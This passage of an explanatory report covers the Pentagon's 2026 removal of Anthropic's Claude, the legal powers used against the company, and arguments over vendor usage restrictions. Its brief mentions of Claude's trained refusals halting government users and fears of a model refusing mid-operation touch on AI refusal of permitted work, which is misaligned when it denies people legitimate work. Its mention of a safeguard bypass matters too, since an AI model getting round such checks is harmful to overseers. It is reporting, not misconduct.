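# The Pentagon's 2026 order to remove Anthropic's AI, and what it means for AI companies' usage policies

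## What did the Pentagon order, and what dispute led to it?

In March 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its units and contractors to remove products made by the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text. Claude can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. American intelligence and defense agencies had used it since 2024, some of them on classified networks. The order came after Anthropic refused to drop two of its conditions for military customers, which banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

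The government took several steps against Anthropic, which came from different officials and differed in scope. Press coverage tends to call all of them "the ban" or "the blacklisting".

| Date (2026) | Step | Who issued it | What it demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Directive on Truth Social | President Donald Trump | Federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology |
| February 27 | Directive on X | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic |
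| March 3 | Supply chain risk designation | Hegseth | Anthropic's exclusion from certain defense procurements |
| March 6, reissued April 2 | Removal order | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | Defense units and contractors remove Anthropic's products from military systems and contract work |

Since September 2025 the department has called itself the Department of War, which is why that name turns up in quotations and titles.

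### How the military came to use Claude

AI companies usually restrict what customers may do with their models. Anthropic lists its restrictions in a usage policy, which is part of its contract with customers. In 2024, it offered two early Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service and made exceptions to the policy for selected agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The policy still banned disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

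Anthropic followed in 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of Claude models built only for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), they refuse less often when given classified material and better understand intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and the languages important to national security agencies. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's actions. The military mostly used the models through other companies' platforms, including that of Palantir, a data analysis firm that had built Claude into its software on classified networks. Anthropic was therefore often supplying the Pentagon's suppliers,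 which later made its products hard to trace.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic to develop prototypes, some of them adapted to the department's own data. Anthropic gave the ceiling as $200 million, which the department could spend but had not promised to. The office announced awards with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025), so the Pentagon had contracts with three other AI developers well before its dispute with Anthropic.

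Anthropic limits what people do with Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running automatic safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and binding customers to a usage policy. The automatic safeguards in Claude Gov are minimal. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military's usage policy was purely contractual. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

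The government vetted Anthropic while the two restrictions were in effect. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, approved Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work. The court found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

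### The two restrictions

By January 2026 the military's version of the usage policy had become fairly permissive, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But according to the court, the policy had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used slightly different terms, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", the latter meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". The bans do not cover lawful foreign intelligence work, which Amodei supported, or partly autonomous weapons like those now used in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defense of democracy. He said that fully autonomous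 weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models are too unreliable to pick targets without a person. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

His objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the models improved. He pointed out that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine those scattered records into a picture of any person's life, and do it for everyone at once. A contract that permits any lawful use would not prevent this.

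The dispute over Anthropic's usage restrictions began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. From December 4, 2025 until March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move off Claude if it wanted a different vendor.

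Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use AI in either of these ways, and Michael argued that federal law and the department's own policies already prohibited both, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If both accounts are right, no existing or planned operation depended on the outcome, and the dispute was over who gets to set the limits.

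### The "any lawful use" memo

On January 9, 2026, during the talks, Hegseth signed a six-page memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). Most of it is about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend.

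On the fifth page, in a passage that redefines "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to add standard "any lawful use" language to any contract through which the department buys AI services. The 180-day deadline was July 8.

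Such a clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. In practice, according to Defense One (2026), a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, whether or not a human is using it.

Hegseth's memo covered every AI supplier and did not name Anthropic. Since the fall, Anthropic had been resisting a demand tied to one platform, but the memo meant that after January 9 it was asking for an exception to a rule for all of the department's AI contracts. On paper, Michael had less room to grant one, though he kept exchanging drafts with Amodei for nearly two more months.

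### The deadline, the directives and the designation

On February 24 Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth and other officials. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

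Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", and repeated that it would help with a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon chose one.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He gave the military up to six months to switch. He also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was a secondary boycott, meaning a ban on third parties' dealings with a company, and it had no exception for civilian business.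 Taken literally, it would have required a boot maker with an army contract to stop using Claude for its accounting.

The two directives were social media posts, but they took effect quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within days. Anthropic answered Hegseth the same evening. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputes his authority for the wider ban, arguing that under the statute a designation could affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contract work.

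At that point Hegseth had announced a designation without formally making one. He made it on March 3. In procurement law a supply chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system on which the government depends, and Hegseth acted under two statutes:

- Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from procurements for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces and weapons.
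- Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA. That act can apply across the whole government, but the Pentagon invoked it only for its own contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors.

According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. Sources disagree about its date because the letters to Anthropic are dated March 3, the company received notice on March 4, and a defense official confirmed the designation to the press on March 5, the day Bloomberg published *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

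Negotiations continued after the formal finding. On the morning of March 4, a day after it, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". On March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the recent conversations as productive and noted that the letter was far narrower than Hegseth's post, since it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two sides did not reach a deal.

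### The removal order

The designation kept Anthropic out of certain purchases. In a separate memo that same week, "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems", Davies ordered Claude removed from systems that already ran it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the memo March 6, as do most other accounts, while the San Francisco court dates it March 5. The memo went out to senior leaders on Monday, March 9, the day Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government.

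Davies told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, and to take them off the lists and marketplaces through which units buy technology. The order is broader than Section 3252 provides for, which covers only national security systems. Officials were to prioritize systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. CBS News also lists cyber warfare among the key systems affected. Davies justified the order by warning that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's daily operations, with potentially catastrophic risks for troops.

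The order extended to contractors. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reported that contracting officers, who manage the department's contracts, had 30 days to notify companies, and that the companies had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180 days. Davies asked much less of contractors than Hegseth had on X. They had to stop using Claude on Pentagon work but could keep using it for everything else.

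Davies reserved for herself the power to grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. If approved, it could keep using Claude past the deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", because most vendors would struggle to certify that nothing of Anthropic's remained in their supply chain. A contractor might not know whether its software contained open-source code that came from Anthropic.

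The military had its own reasons to want exemptions. In early March, Claude was the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and forces fighting the war with Iran were using it to sift and summarize intelligence reports. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

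### The April reissue and the end of the phase-out

Davies issued the order again on April 2. Breaking Defense obtained the second memo and reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) that it matched the first almost word for word. The one important difference was that Davies had dropped the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The new memo also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27.

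The Pentagon did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment, so the reason for the change can only be inferred. A week earlier, on March 26, the San Francisco court had temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, and a memo without the risk finding would be less vulnerable to that ruling. The FASCSA designation remained in force, and agencies kept directing contractors to comply with it.

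The order was slow to pass down the hierarchy. *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which the defense manufacturer General Atomics sent out in April, still repeats the March wording about an unacceptable risk. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, only on May 21. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove them by September 1, four weeks before the department's deadline, to leave time for processing and contract changes.

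In July, the law firm Mayer Brown said that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, were sending contractors certification demands with different deadlines and scopes. Some demands involved ticking a box, and the firm had seen one form worded so badly that a company could arguably tick either box. Large contractors sent their subcontractors their own questionnaires, asking whether any product or lower-tier vendor relied on Claude and whether the company planned to adopt Anthropic's products. Many questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer carried legal risk. Some of the requests arguably went beyond what the contracts required, and the firm advised its clients to certify no more than they had checked.

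The removal went ahead while judges disagreed about its legal basis. The San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon on September 25, four days before the deadline, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 5, Kali Hays and Daniel Bush of the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The department says it has "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it has removed them from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting.

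## What means does the US government have to press an AI company over its usage policy?

When the US government dislikes a supplier's terms, it has stronger options than buying from someone else. It used or threatened seven kinds of pressure against Anthropic, which the table lists roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Means | What the law requires | Who has to comply | Process for the company | Status with Anthropic |
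|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Ordinary purchasing rules | The agency itself | None needed | Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 2026 |
| Requiring a contract clause | A policy decision | Companies that want the contract | Negotiation | Demanded from fall 2025 |
| Ending a contract | Respect for the contract's terms and the Constitution | The contractor | A lawsuit afterward | Done in March 2026 |
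| Ban across federal agencies | Debarment, or exclusion orders under FASCSA | All agencies, and contractors on federal work | Notice and a chance to respond | Ordered on February 27 without either procedure |
| Supply chain risk designation | Written findings that a risk exists and that milder measures will not do | Pentagon units, and contractors on Pentagon work | None under Section 3252; under Section 4713, 30 days to respond, with delays in urgent cases | Done on March 3 |
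| Secondary boycott | An act of Congress | Every company that does business with the military | None | Announced on February 27; the government later conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | A presidential judgment about national defense needs | Any company able to supply | Limited grounds for refusal, then a lawsuit | Threatened on February 24 |

### The powers of an ordinary buyer

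Both sides in the lawsuits accept that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic, called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon can switch suppliers without making a finding against the old one. But switching puts little pressure on a company that is willing to leave, as Anthropic was. The Pentagon also had no model other than Anthropic's running on its classified systems.

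Hegseth could also make his terms a condition of every sale, as he did in January with the "any lawful use" clause. A company that refused the clause would lose the work, so the pressure on it depended on how much it wanted the contract and whether its rivals would sign.

The government can go further and cancel an existing contract. Hegseth threatened to do this in his February ultimatum, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. After the designation, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A contractor can sue for breach and has some First Amendment protection. Since *Umbehr*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about a canceled county contract, courts have weighed a contractor's free speech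 against the government's interest in running its operations well. The government therefore has a stronger legal position when it drops a supplier over the supplier's terms than when it does so over the supplier's criticism. The courts later disagreed about which of these had motivated Hegseth.

### A ban across federal agencies

Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law in the February 27 directives, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a law firm's alert to contractors.

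*Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a briefing from another law firm, Venable, describes two established ways to shut a company out of the whole government. One is debarment, the usual procedure against contractors that the government considers unfit. The company normally gets to defend itself first, and federal rules forbid using debarment as punishment. Contractors also generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products.

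The government can also use an exclusion order under FASCSA, which starts with a recommendation from a council of federal agencies. A government-wide exclusion requires separate orders from the defense secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company gets 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found no sign that the government had taken any of these steps before Trump's post. It had still issued no FASCSA order by the spring, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal briefing.

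Agencies obeyed the president anyway. State Department officials gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "[p]er POTUS". The National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders, and the General Services Administration removed it from a government-wide purchasing program. Trump had also threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it was not helpful during the phase-out. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that Anthropic could challenge each canceled contract separately, but by then the agencies had already cut off access.

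### What the two supply chain laws say

The designation had a firmer legal basis. Hegseth acted under two sections of the U.S. Code, Section 3252 (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) and Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*). The two laws share much of their wording, but Section 4713 is broader.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
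| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
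| What the law covers | National security systems and the information technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services, telecommunications and devices with "embedded or incidental" computing |
| Milder measures | The secretary must find that they "are not reasonably available" | Same requirement |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". Endrias and Rozenshtein argue that because the term appears alongside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must mean someone with hostile intent toward the supply chain, which would exclude a company in an open contract dispute. This argument is harder to apply to Section 4713, which covers "any person" and ends its list of acts with "otherwise manipulate". If openly limiting what customers may do with a product counts as manipulating it, an ordinary usage policy can be a supply chain risk. Judges have since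 disagreed about whether the wording covers this.

Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He argued that the usage policy created a supply chain risk as Section 3252 defines it, because Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms". He also warned that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation.

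Both laws let the Pentagon refuse to buy from a supplier and tell its contractors not to use that supplier as a subcontractor. The second power mattered more in this case because Claude would have remained inside Palantir's software if the Pentagon had only canceled its own agreement with Anthropic.

The laws differ most in how they treat the company. Under Section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, put his findings in writing and notify committees of Congress, but he does not have to warn the supplier. If he limits disclosure of his reasons on national security grounds, the law also restricts court review. Until December 2024, he needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence official's risk assessment. Congress then dropped that step from the statute, though the Pentagon's regulations still require the assessment.

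Section 4713 normally gives a supplier 30 days to argue against its exclusion before the agency head decides. The agency head can postpone the notice if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then hear the supplier as soon as practicable. Anthropic received notice on March 4 of an exclusion that was already in effect, which Section 4713 allows only in urgent cases. A supplier then has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, for judicial review. No other court can provide it, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. The court ruled for the Pentagon in September.

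Both laws also require the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available but did not discuss any.

### Laws written with foreign sabotage in mind

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 in the defense authorization act for 2011. In a 2010 report, a Senate committee warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon to attacks on its networks. The committee worried that suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. In its 2012 instructions for using the law, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

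Section 4713 followed in 2018 as part of Congress's *SECURE Technology Act*. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the debates behind it were about foreign companies that an adversary might control, namely the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The text is less clear, so it helps Anthropic less than this history does. Nothing in the definition limits the risk to foreigners, and another clause says that an agency may not exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because of foreign ownership.

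The government had hardly used FASCSA or Section 3252 before 2026. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of one public case. In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a FASCSA order against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The order covered only contracts with intelligence agencies. Mortlock and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon had used Section 3252 against Kaspersky and Huawei, but this appears to be a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* agrees with Endrias and Rozenshtein that the government had never publicly designated a company under that law. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep its reasons secret, so some cases may never have become public.

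### The secondary boycott

Section 3252 lists three actions the Pentagon may take, all of which concern its own purchases and the subcontracts under them. It does not authorize a secondary boycott like the one in Hegseth's post on X.

The nearest precedent is Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, in which Congress barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei or ZTE. Venable points out that it applies even to equipment a contractor uses only for its private business. Hegseth wanted a similar effect without a statute, and his ban was wider because it also barred contractors from selling to Anthropic. Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic runs Claude on their cloud services. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have lost much of the computing power it needs.

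The government later conceded in court that no statute supported this part of the post. Hegseth had still not withdrawn it when the San Francisco court ruled in late August. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it and said the department "will take action as needed".

A ban without legal force can still frighten companies. The Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires, so it could quietly pass over contractors that kept doing business with Anthropic, and they would struggle to prove why they lost the work. Three days after the post, Mortlock and colleagues warned their clients about this kind of informal enforcement and said the Pentagon might also threaten those contractors with designations of their own.

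### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to direct private industry for national defense. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but dropped the threat within days. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined the threat the day after Hegseth made it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

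The act's main provision gives the government two powers. The first, which it uses regularly, puts government orders ahead of a company's other business. For Anthropic, that would have meant serving the Pentagon before other customers. The second is much stronger. It lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and it lets him allocate goods and services on conditions he sets. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. President Joe Biden had already applied the act to AI, but under a different part that only allowed him to demand information from developers.

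Whether the stronger power could override a usage policy depends on what the government asks for. If the Pentagon had demanded Claude without the contractual limits but left the model unchanged, it could have argued that it was ordering an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could have replied that it does not sell Claude to anyone without those limits, so the Pentagon was ordering a product that did not exist. By default, companies may refuse orders for things they do not supply, although the Commerce Department can override that rule. Rozenshtein thought that neither side had a sure case but that the act's broad wording arguably favored the government.

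A demand to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts might treat a developer's training choices as speech that the government cannot dictate. Rozenshtein compared such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A New York judge refused one of those requests. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies.

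The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have removed them without retraining the model. That might not have given it everything it wanted, because Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some tasks. The D.C. Circuit noted that such refusals had stopped government users more than once. In one case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

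Disobeying an order under the act is a crime. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. But he thought Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior.

The threat also risked weakening support for the act in Congress, which has to renew it periodically. The latest extension ran only through September 2026. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

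### Why critics called the threats contradictory

Hegseth presented the designation and the Defense Production Act as alternatives at the same meeting. To designate Anthropic, he had to find that its products endangered military systems. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating the same products as essential to the military. According to Venable, some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position". The San Francisco court later cited the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

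Endrias and Rozenshtein noticed the same problem when Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk but kept Claude on military networks for up to six more months. They also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced his ban.

The two threats fit together better if the Pentagon feared Anthropic's terms rather than the model itself. A military that relies on Claude has reason to worry about a supplier that can refuse some uses. It could solve the problem by taking away the supplier's right to refuse or by dropping the supplier. Endrias and Rozenshtein concede that it is a real concern if a vendor can restrict the use of its product during operations, but they think the Pentagon could have dealt with it by letting the contract lapse and moving to a competitor. Fear of the terms would explain why Hegseth made both threats,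 but not why he needed a law about sabotage.

### The June 2026 export controls

The government used another power on June 12, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had described the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely because of its cyberattack capabilities. Fable 5 was a version for the public, with safeguards meant to block them.

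The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The company said it had no choice but to shut off Fable and Mythos for everyone, and did so that evening. Its older models stayed available.

The Commerce Department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case and would produce similar results on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

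The government did not publish its export control order against Anthropic or the order's legal basis. The most likely basis is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access to the models returned the next day.

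No official has tied the order to the dispute over military use. The Commerce Department's stated worry was that Anthropic's restrictions were too easy to get around, whereas the Pentagon had objected that the company restricted Claude too much. Some observers still suspected further punishment, because the Commerce Department had singled out one developer. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote on X that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

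## Why do the order's defenders say a supplier should not restrict lawful military use?

Two earlier decisions led to the removal order, and a person can support one without the other. The Pentagon first demanded that AI companies accept an "any lawful use" clause. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, although he could have bought from another supplier. Arguments about democratic control and reliability mostly support the contract demand. To justify the designation, the government also had to show that Anthropic's products were dangerous to have in military systems, so it argued that it could not trust the company and that Claude might spread through contractors.

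### Michael's memo and declarations

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's entire rationale for the designation is in Michael's four-page memo of March 2, 2026. He wrote it on the first business day after Hegseth announced the decision on X. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job for AI. He was therefore assessing Anthropic as a threat while negotiating a contract with it.

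Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown in steps from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation". He said it increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic then used the talks for its own public relations, he wrote, and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, its leadership questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though the existing terms clearly allowed that use. Michael concluded that the company had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

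He later explained his reasoning more fully in two declarations filed in the San Francisco lawsuit, dated March 17 and March 24. In them, he gives his account of the incidents behind the memo. Between the first declaration and the second, he changed his mind about how Anthropic might interfere with the military's use of Claude.

### Who should decide how the military fights?

Defenders of the Pentagon argue that if the law allows a military use, a supplier should not be able to forbid it. Elected officials decide when and how the United States fights, within laws that Congress writes and courts enforce. Voters can replace a president who misuses AI, but they have no say over who runs an AI company. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that a company cannot sell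 AI to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, made the same case in a brief supporting the government. Its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot reasonably become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

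Amodei accepted much of this, writing in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a company that declines to supply its product for one purpose does not stop the military from using another product for that purpose, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. By Thayer's standard, Anthropic was free to leave. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon had no other model on its classified systems, so for a few months a refusal by Anthropic would have worked rather like a veto.

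Anthropic also had different grounds for its two restrictions. In a January 15 email to Michael, Amodei said that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise. This is a good argument on autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer may know better than its customer what the product cannot safely do, but it is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its main objection, however, was that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and defenders can reply that updating the law is Congress's job.

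But Congress also wrote the law that Hegseth used. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect" but points out that Congress prescribed how to use that power. If the military should answer to elected lawmakers, it should follow their procedures when it excludes a supplier.

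### Could Claude fail the military mid-operation?

Michael traced his worry about reliability to the US raid in early January 2026 that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Michael said on a podcast that he had imagined the software going down or refusing a request during the next such operation, leaving troops at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth, and the department's leaders saw that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

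A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work, even if the supplier would have good reasons for withholding it. Thayer argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

The incident that worried Michael was less dramatic than his memo suggests. In his March 17 declaration, he said an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. He did not say that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and the government's files do not show whether the executive was asking about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the task. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

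#### The disputed phone call

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" comes from a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. According to his March 24 declaration, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two restrictions.

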